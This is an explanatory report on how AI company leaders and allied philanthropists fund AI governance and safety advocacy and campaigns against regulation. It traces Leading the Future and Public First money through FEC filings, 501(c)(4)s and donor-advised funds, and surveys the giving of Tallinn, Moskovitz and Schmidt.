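# Do AI company leaders fund AI governance and safety advocacy?

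## What counts as funding AI governance, and who are the donors?

AI governance means the laws, standards and institutions that control how companies build, test and release artificial intelligence. People who want to change them need money to pay for policy analysts, lobbyists, advertisements and, in election years, campaigns. In the United States, some of the largest sums now come from people and firms that grew rich from AI, and these donors do not all want the same rules.

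Many AI company leaders say they favour some oversight. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with President Donald Trump, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord leaves room for binding rules later, but its measures, including safety audits, are largely voluntary, so signing it commits the companies to little. To find out whether the signers also spend money to support stronger rules or to stop them, we need to know who gave, what the money was for, which legal route it took and whether it has arrived.

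### The donors

An AI company leader is a founder, senior executive or major investor of a company that builds frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. California and New York both set the threshold for these models at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders include Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz or "a16z", invests in AI companies. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are separate donors from their leaders, and employees such as engineers are separate from both.

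News coverage can attribute a leader's personal gift to the company. Below its headline, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes election groups as "backed by OpenAI, a16z, and others". A few lines later, it names the people who paid: Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman. Brockman's gift is good evidence of what he wants but weaker evidence of what OpenAI wants, since a company has a board, other shareholders and its own lobbyists, and may take a different position. Recording the gift under both Brockman and OpenAI also counts the same dollars twice. A venture firm's gifts do not reveal the view of any one company it invests in, because those companies may disagree about a given bill.

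Anthropic's co-founders, its employees and the company itself are separate donors. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that the company matched early employees' donations three to one and now plans a fund with 5% of its shares. Suppose an engineer in the matching programme gives a food bank $1,000 and Anthropic adds $3,000. The engineer and Anthropic are both donors, but the engineer chose the cause and Amodei had no part in it.

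One unusual donor is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it. Olson values that stake at about $130 billion, but the figure doesn't show how much the foundation has donated.

### Five destinations

What a recipient does with the money matters more than how the donor describes it. Sorted that way, gifts go to five destinations:

1. Governance and safety advocacy is work to win laws, standards or public support for stronger oversight of AI. Anthropic, the company, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that wants more public visibility into AI companies and controls on chip exports, as Axios reported in *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*.
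2. Technical safety research is research on making or testing AI systems so that they behave safely, with no campaign for rules. A new centre at Binghamton University in New York, with $55 million in donations and other capital behind it, will evaluate advanced systems independently, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
3. AI adoption and community charity helps people use AI, or helps the places and workers it touches. Anthropic's discounts for nonprofits belong here.
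4. Unrelated causes are everything else that donors support. In 2010, long before Anthropic existed, Amodei explained a donation of his on the blog of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and weighed the death of an adult against the death of an infant. That is global health.
5. Campaigns for lighter regulation work to prevent, weaken or override AI rules. The best-known vehicle is Leading the Future, which by Axios's count had raised more than $125 million from Brockman, a16z and others when Anthropic made its gift.

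Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic in effect told Olson's readers that its safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) will stay within the company. That work may be valuable, but it is a business expense rather than a gift to an outside group. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. Most people would call that a policy question, but the money counts as governance advocacy only if the recipients press for stronger oversight of AI, so funding a retraining scheme would not count.

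### The legal routes

American law limits each funding route differently, and the public can identify donors on only some of them. Federal law caps campaign gifts, which go directly to a candidate. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work without publicly naming its donors. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, a category that includes foundations and most think tanks, and may not take part in elections.

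A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. Donors get the tax deduction when they put money in and recommend grants later, sometimes years later. A corporate grant comes from a company's own funds. Lobbying is direct pressure on legislators and officials over particular measures, by a company's staff or firms it hires.

Campaigns combine these routes. Public First Action works with two super PACs, one for each party. Leading the Future is itself a super PAC and has an affiliated advocacy group, Build American AI. Donors can also make restricted gifts, which the recipient may use only for stated purposes. Anthropic required that its contribution be used only for policy education, according to Stan. That makes it advocacy money rather than election money, but when one donor covers a group's education budget, the group has more money left for other things.

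Anthropic's planned fund, which could reach $100 billion, will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving anywhere. That promise rules out the most direct ways of supporting or opposing AI laws, but the fund could still pay for research or public education about AI policy if Anthropic chose.

### Pledged, committed, paid

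A pledge is a stated intention to give, a commitment is an approved or contracted grant, and a disbursement is money the donor has paid. For example, if a hypothetical founder owns shares worth $1 billion and announces that 80% of them will go to charity, that is a pledge of $800 million. A year later, the founder signs an agreement to give an AI policy group $30 million over three years, which is a commitment. The founder then transfers the first $10 million, which is a disbursement and the only part of the money the group can spend so far. If the shares had lost half their value during that year, the pledge would have fallen to $400 million even though the founder had not broken a promise.

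Suppose the founder then moves $200 million into a donor-advised fund. The tax authorities treat this as a completed gift, but the policy group receives nothing more until the fund pays out. Suppose the founder also gives $12 million to a super PAC that opposes state AI laws. A donor's net position is what the donor has paid for stronger AI rules minus what the donor has paid against them. The founder's net position is therefore $10 million minus $12 million, or minus $2 million, regardless of what the founder has pledged.

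Reporters use "pledge" and "commitment" loosely. Olson, for example, uses both for Anthropic's 5% fund. It is a pledge until somebody signs a grant, and the $100 billion figure depends on the company being valued at $2 trillion when it goes public.

### What the political money is about

Most of the election money concerns federal preemption: whether Congress should pass a national law that overrides the states' own AI laws.

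The dispute centres on three state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers. These laws are narrower than the dispute suggests. In both California and New York, the heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the New York law, "catastrophic risk" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

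Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. House Republicans then failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut states with "onerous" ones off from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework under which states could keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers, but "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission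 sought comment on a statement that would treat some state laws as already preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. As of early December 2026, no act of Congress overrides the state laws.

People who want one light national framework have a valid point about conflicting duties. At a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data needed to do so. On this argument, small firms suffer most and may leave some states. The frontier laws are a weaker example. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's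 deadline, and the laws' revenue thresholds spare small firms the heavier duties.

Others worry about economic growth and the race with China. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, who argued one side in Semafor's *Debatable*, warned of some 1,200 state proposals and laws. Most of those are proposals; of the 1,134 bills that Schruers's association counted in 2025, states enacted 131. The association also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, but the estimate rests on its own assumptions. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues more modestly that a light federal law could meet the core concerns without giving up innovation.

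Defenders of state rules answer that the states acted because Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said of a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The White House had helped defeat his AI safety bill in February. He later joined 202 other state lawmakers in a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The signers expected the industry to use the freeze in court against other state measures. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, argued that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

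Some politicians want federal powers well beyond anything a state has tried. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. It is one of many bills the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

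A person can favour both preemption and strong rules. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, combines the two. It would require annual audits of large developers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the broader draft behind the Act to be the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but still a net loss as written because of its sweeping preemption. A gift to a group that supports "a national standard" therefore does not show by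 itself whether the donor favours strong or light regulation. It counts as funding for lighter regulation if the group wants to remove state rules and replace them with weaker ones or none.

The November 2026 elections changed the odds by giving Democrats both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override weaker state laws but keep stronger ones, which is known as floor preemption. Obernolte has not agreed to this, and Trump can veto whatever passes. For now, the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, from CBS News, reports that one of these, a framework for testing frontier models, was finished in August but has not been published. At the debate in December, neither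 Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. The New York and Illinois laws take effect days before the new Congress sits.

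## What do public records reveal about this money, and what do they hide?

No American agency keeps a single register of a rich person's gifts. Evidence of AI company leaders' giving is spread across several sets of records, which different laws created for different purposes. A gift may appear in one, several or none of them.

| Record | What it shows | When it appears | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
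| Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings | Super PACs' donors, transfers between committees, payees, and the candidates that advertisements support or oppose | Advertisements within 24 or 48 hours; donors monthly, quarterly or, in years without federal elections, sometimes only twice a year | The people behind a nonprofit donor; a payee's subcontractors |
| Form 990, the tax return of charities and 501(c)(4)s | Total income and spending; larger grants to other groups | Usually 5 to 11 months after the financial year ends | Donors' names, in the public copy |
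| Form 990-PF, the tax return of private foundations | Every grant, and the foundation's large donors | The same | What happens to a grant after a donor-advised fund receives it |
| Federal lobbying reports | Total spending, the bills and agencies lobbied, the lobbyists' names | 20 days after each quarter | Which side of a bill the client took |
| State campaign records | Gifts and spending in state races | Varies by state | Anything outside that state |
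| Share-offering filings | The stakes of executives, directors and large shareholders | Before the shares go on sale | Where any donated shares end up |
| Funders' own grant databases | Recipient, amount and purpose | When the funder chooses | Whatever the funder leaves out |

Tax returns are the slowest public records to appear. A 501(c)(4) that spent money on the November 2026 election has until May 2027 to file its return for that year, or November 2027 with an extension. Until then, outsiders may not know the size of its budget. In March 2026 Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports President Trump's AI agenda, appeared, claiming to have $100 million to spend. Almost three months later, Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, searched federal and state records and found no spending (*What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*). A spokesperson replied that reports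 of the group's spending were accurate, but no public record could show whether that was true.

Google's and Meta's advertising archives fill a little of this gap. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, does not name its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimates from the archives' data that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 by early March on advertisements that collect supporters' contact details. FEC data identify one donor, Leading the Future itself, which had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025.

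Lobbying reports come out quickly but lack detail. A company that spent three months lobbying for a bill and a rival that spent the same months lobbying against it can file reports that list the same bill number and the same sum.

State records matter because federal records cover only federal races. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, searched Florida's database and found that Leading the Future was the only contributor to American Mission Florida, a committee that supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. Finding the network's full political spending requires repeating that search in each state.

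Share-offering filings help show how much a leader could give. Anthropic has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL, a Utah broadcaster carrying an Associated Press report, puts the co-founders' 80% pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. At that valuation, the company's planned 5% fund would hold about $75 billion, not $100 billion. Directors and senior executives of listed companies must also report gifts of shares within two business days, but they do not have to name the recipient.

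Grant databases are the easiest of these records to use, but they are the only ones that are entirely voluntary, so a missing entry does not show that no grant was made. An entry often records a commitment rather than a payment.

### From a donor to an advertisement

FEC filings are detailed enough to trace most of the path of one donor's money. On 12 September 2025 Greg Brockman gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, and his wife Anna gave the same amount. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) first disclosed these gifts to the public twenty weeks later, on 30 January.

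Leading the Future mostly passes its money to affiliated super PACs, which buy the advertisements. Think Big backs Democrats and American Mission backs Republicans. Each had received $20 million by early November 2026, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

On 10 June 2026 Think Big filed a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Three entries name Alex Bores and list $244,444 for cable and streaming advertising, $23,333 for digital advertising and $7,889 for television. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI law, was then running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of political spending, classes the $8.2 million Think Big spent on Bores as opposition. Readers can therefore use online sources to trace a connection from OpenAI's president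 to advertisements against Bores.

Think Big also received $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. Because Think Big pools the money it receives, nobody can say whose money bought which advertisement.

These filings are hard to add up because they can list the same gift more than once. Leading the Future's year-end report lists $25 million from a16z, then $12.5 million each under Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz to attribute the firm's gift to its partners. The three entries describe one $25 million gift, and the report's total of $50.1 million counts it once. a16z gave another $25 million in February 2026. The Campaign Legal Center's donor list shows $50 million from a16z and another $25 million from each partner, which brings the network's funding to the often-quoted $125 million. Koltai gives the same total. Citation Needed counts the a16z money once and gets $75.1 million.

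The lower figure is consistent with the group's spending and remaining cash. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by Koltai's count, and its whole network reported $34 million in hand in October, so it cannot have received much more than $86 million. Early in 2026, the group claimed to have raised $125 million when its filings showed about $50 million, but that claim may have included pledges.

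Transfers within a network can also cause double counting. Public First, a super PAC on the other side, passed $4 million to its Democratic affiliate, so adding the two committees' receipts counts that money twice. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to political groups, but this industry-wide total combines money for stronger rules with money against them.

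The filings also contain mistakes. In August 2026 the treasurer of Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic affiliate, answered FEC questions about late reports and mismatched amounts. In its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), the PAC promised new procedures to address the late reports. It attributed the mismatches, including a refunded advertisement still listed at its original price, to the FEC's filing software.

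### The Delaware companies

Think Big's June report lists Lantern Production Consultants LLC, whose address is a rented mailbox in Sparks, Nevada, as the only payee for every advertisement. The report does not identify who filmed the advertisements or booked the airtime.

In October 2026 the Intercept reported that Leading the Future's network had routed more than $30 million, most of its expenses that year, through newly created Delaware corporations. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the article, breaks the spending down into $21.3 million by Think Big through Lantern and $17.4 million by American Mission through Summit Ridge Media Group.

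The Campaign Legal Center had complained to the FEC about both companies in May. Federal law requires political committees to name everyone they pay more than $200 in a year. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee need not name its vendor's subcontractors. But the opinion relied on the vendor being a separate business that negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients.

The complaint argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge do not fit that description. Both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, both use mail centres in Nevada, and neither has a website or any apparent client outside the network. Within months, Think Big was sending them 96.8% of its spending and American Mission 94.4%, for services ranging from polling to television.

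This evidence is circumstantial, and the complaint acknowledges that public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or staff. The law is also unsettled. In a similar case, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss the complaint. They explained in 2022 that a committee must name subcontractors only when its vendor is a mere conduit. The Campaign Legal Center is challenging the dismissal in court.

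Leading the Future did not respond to the Intercept, though it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. Nobody has ruled on the complaint, and the FEC lacks the quorum it needs to act. According to the news outlet NOTUS, the agency has a backlog of hundreds of investigations.

The complaint is about who received the money. Public filings list Leading the Future's own donors, so the Delaware companies do not hide how much Brockman or a16z gave.

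### A donor nobody can name

Bores also had allies with AI money. Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that supported him, spent $15.03 million on his race, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). On the day Think Big filed its report, the PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed a $212,520 television purchase and a $209,269 digital purchase, both naming him.

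Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million from Public First Action. Public records don't show who gave Public First Action its money, because the group is a 501(c)(4) and doesn't have to name its donors.

Public First Action's only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which barred the use of its money to influence federal elections. If the group respected that condition, its transfers to super PACs came entirely from other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made this argument when the transfers totaled $5.5 million. The group declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of general policy. By Koltai's figures, it had transferred $24.3 million to three super PACs by November.

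A donor who gives directly to one of those super PACs does appear by name. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But Public First filed its *FEC Form 3X* (2026) for April to June on 15 July, after Bores had lost the primary. Some groups delay disclosure on purpose. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes how the super PAC Lead Left timed its reports to keep donors hidden until after the primaries it was trying to influence, though the watchdog concedes that the timing was legal.

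Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave the Public First network $500,000 in his own name, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, but it is awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. It also hinders an inquiry like this one more than the Delaware companies do, because a donor's net position can still be calculated when a vendor is unknown, but not when the donor is unknown.

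### Two legal limits

A 501(c)(4) may not make election work its primary activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that election work must be less than half of its spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. On that reading, Public First Action's $24.3 million for super PACs means it must spend more than $24.3 million on other work. Anthropic's gifts, $40 million by Koltai's count, could pay for that work and so allow the group to spend more of other donors' money on elections.

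The two kinds of work are also hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Because the advertisements did not tell anyone how to vote, they do not necessarily count as election work.

The second limit is that companies with federal contracts may not contribute to federal campaigns or super PACs, although their executives may give their own money. Brockman and his wife gave in a "personal capacity", and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. Perplexity, an AI search company and federal contractor, appears in Leading the Future's report through a $100,000 gift from Perplex AI Inc., which Transformer describes as a technically separate entity.

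The public also learned of Anthropic's restriction because of the ban. News outlets had assumed for weeks that the company's first $20 million would pay for campaign advertisements. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the contractor rules.

Enforcement is weak. The FEC fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 gift to a super PAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*. A contractor that gave through a 501(c)(4) would be much harder to catch because its name would not be public. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has done this.

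### Donor-advised funds and a missing stake

Public records can hide charitable donations just as completely. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds such as Daffy, according to KSL. Suppose an Anthropic engineer gives Daffy $2 million in shares, and two years later Daffy sends $100,000 to an AI policy institute on the engineer's recommendation.

Daffy's tax return will list the grant alongside those it made for its other customers. The public copy of the institute's return won't name any donors. Someone who read both returns would conclude that the money came from Daffy. If the engineer never recommends a grant, the $2 million can stay in the account indefinitely, because federal law sets no deadline for paying it out.

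These funds cannot give to super PACs, but they can give to think tanks and research groups, where much of the support for AI governance would go.

The gap in public records is even larger for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They formed Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work. Their spokesperson told the New York Times that in 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. KSL repeats the statement and calls the nonprofit "undisclosed".

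Outsiders who don't know the organization's name can't look up how many shares it holds, whether it has sold any or which causes it supports. A private foundation would have to name the couple as donors in its public tax return, but a public charity, such as the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, could leave their names out of the public copy. The description given by the couple's spokesperson may be accurate, but the public can't yet confirm it independently.

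### What no record can settle

Even complete records would not reveal donors' motives. A company might pay for AI safety advocacy because its leaders fear a catastrophe, or because they expect new rules to burden their competitors more. The filing would look the same either way. Advertisements are also a poor guide to motive. Leading the Future's money paid for one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI.

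Filings also can't show what would have happened without a gift. Cohen told Transformer that the OpenAI and a16z super PAC "motivated me in particular", so some of the money for stronger rules may have been given only because others were spending to oppose them. If Anthropic had given nothing to Public First Action, other donors might have made up the difference, or the group might have stayed small.

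Even a donor's net position is provisional. In the election filings traced here, Amodei's is plus $1 million and Greg Brockman's is minus $12.5 million. A donation from either man to a 501(c)(4) would change his figure, and the public might never learn of it.

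## Who has paid for AI safety and governance organisations, and do those donors own AI companies?

Well before the fortunes of 2026, a handful of rich people paid for most of the groups that studied AI's dangers or pressed for AI laws. Several of these donors had invested early in AI companies, partly because they feared the technology and wanted to influence who built it. The investors Anthropic named when it announced its first large funding round in May 2021 included four that also fund AI safety: Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit.

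### Elon Musk's early gift

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before, for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI held an open competition and that July chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. Most of the teams were university computer scientists, though a few grants funded work on law, economics and policy.

Musk was an investor in DeepMind, the British AI laboratory, until Google bought it in 2014. At the end of 2015 he helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and gave it roughly $40 million before falling out with its other leaders. In March 2023 he signed an FLI letter asking laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. Less than four months later he announced a new competitor, xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

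Musk has given most of his charitable money to other causes, including schools in Texas and a $100 million prize for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The Musk Foundation kept supporting FLI for some years, and in 2023 Reuters, citing the European Union's lobbying register, still described it as the institute's main funder. But in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given FLI tokens worth about $665 million, more than sixty times Musk's original gift. FLI now relies largely on this cryptocurrency money to campaign for some of the strictest AI rules proposed.

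Manifund, a platform that itself makes AI safety grants, profiles thirteen AI safety funders in its ongoing survey, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Neither Musk nor his foundation is among them.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded FLI, invested early in DeepMind and sat on its board. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Forbes estimates that he invested about $60 million in the company in total and that his 1.15% stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offering price, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. His exact holding is not public, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. He cannot sell yet, because early shareholders must wait several months after the flotation.

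He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that he invested to "displace money that doesn't care". By 2023 he thought the plan had failed. Anthropic and the other laboratories he had backed would not sign the FLI letter, and he believed competition had pushed even the careful ones too far.

Tallinn's giving is unusually easy to check against his promises because the five-year pledge he made in 2020 set the amount by formula. For 2024 he owed 20,000 times that year's lowest price of one unit of Ethereum's currency, or $42 million. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reported that his donations had funded $51 million in grants in 2024.

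Much of this money moves through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has no large endowment and mainly organises other people's decisions. For each applicant, every outside evaluator sets a curve estimating how much good another dollar would do as the grant grows. Tallinn sets similar curves for the evaluators, recording how far he wants to defer to each of them. Software uses these curves to divide the money, and he can adjust the result. Tallinn was therefore willing to fund the grants on the list, but other people may have picked them. In 2025, for example, the fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Three evaluators on a track concerned with freedom accounted for nearly all of that sum, and the six on the main track accounted for only $46,000.

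The fund's first round, in late 2019, distributed $2 million, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Its 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, all from Tallinn, but grantees had received only $6.15 million of it when the fund published its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Another $9.7 million would be paid only if they found other donors to match it, a condition Tallinn added to push them towards wider fundraising.

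According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about 86% of the 2025 money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Separating research from policy takes more judgement. Five grantees press directly for laws or for public support for them: the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and the Secure AI Project. Together they were due $3.8 million, or 11% of the round. Including policy institutes, legal groups and others that mainly try to inform governments raises the share to about a third. That is the upper end for governance and safety advocacy, because some of those groups, such as the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, don't consistently favour stronger rules.

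Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026, and the main round grew to $63.13 million, of which Tallinn is to pay $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. On the same broad definition, policy groups get only about a fifth of each man's money, or about $7 million from Tallinn and $6 million from Moskovitz. None of the five campaigning groups from 2025 is on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list for 2026. The list does not include reasons, and the groups may have found money elsewhere or not applied. The fund's chief executive has admitted that some applications the evaluators favoured did not go through, in a year of "confusion and uncertainty" over the process.

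The list does include PauseAI Global, a protest movement that wants to stop the development of more powerful AI. It is due about $1 million from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. If it succeeded, Anthropic could not build its next model, and Tallinn's shares would presumably lose much of their value. His stated priorities for the fund also include speed limits on AI, liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches. Among the field's older donors, Tallinn is the clearest case of a person funding advocacy for rules that would cost him money.

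His share of the 2026 round equals roughly 0.2% of the estimated value of his Anthropic stake, though he cannot yet turn that stake into cash. He has also promised $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new grant process modelled on the fund's, if other donors match it. He has promised at least $5 million more towards a prize for AI laboratories that inspect one another's security.

### Moskovitz, Tuna and Coefficient Giving

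The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna finance mainly from his Facebook fortune. Until November 2025 it was called Open Philanthropy.

Its best-known early AI grant went to an AI developer. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI had no shareholders then, so the money bought no equity, but Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, got a seat on the board. Open Philanthropy explained that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, meaning a chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety. Its public write-up also disclosed some close personal ties. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis went on to co-found Anthropic, and Karnofsky, now Daniela's husband, works there too,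 according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

The couple's own financial tie is the Anthropic stake they moved into an unnamed nonprofit in 2025. Meta (formerly Facebook) also builds large AI models, so whatever part of their fortune is still in Meta shares depends on AI too. The size of that holding is not public.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training, events and recruitment) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

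These are commitments, and the large ones will take years to pay out. The biggest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. Coefficient took twelve days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into the field.

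None of these four is a campaign for legislation. Coefficient also funds policy work and has hired Caleb Watney to lead it in Washington, but its September post gives no total for that work, and the $351 million covers only research, security and fieldbuilding. Its public grants database lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million from its AI fund in 2025, but puts policy and research under one heading and leaves out some of the largest awards. Manifund could not find the Resolution grant or the new Redwood grant there. Outsiders can therefore see that the most important donor gives very large sums to technical research, but they cannot work out how much it gives to advocates of stronger rules.

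Moskovitz also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Besides PauseAI Global, the policy groups he funds this way include the Effective Institutions Project ($1.7 million), the Oxford China Policy Lab ($1.2 million) and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology ($553,000).

Coefficient also pays for some of the journalism about this subject. It is the primary funder of Transformer, which discloses the fact.

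### Eric Schmidt and the companies' joint fund

Eric Schmidt ran Google for a decade, and most of his wealth comes from its shares. Anthropic named him as one of its investors in 2021. Through Schmidt Sciences, he and his wife Wendy gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, and Manifund expects them to give about $20 million in 2026. By November, the foundation had not announced any winners from the three calls for proposals it closed this year.

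All of this is technical research. The projects in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include methods for detecting whether a model has already seen the questions in a test, defences against hidden instructions planted in web pages, and studies of whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. The foundation says it funds basic safety science because everybody benefits from the results, which gives companies little commercial reason to do the work themselves. That is a good argument for giving a grant to a university laboratory, but it isn't relevant to whether governments should regulate Google. Schmidt has supported policy work elsewhere, notably through the Special Competitive Studies Project, but that project focuses mainly on keeping the United States ahead of China.

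Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations also contributed. The fund had a little over $10 million for research and independent evaluations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It paid out most of that in 2024 and 2025, has announced no grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. The eight contributors together raised less in three years than Tallinn alone offered in the 2025 round.

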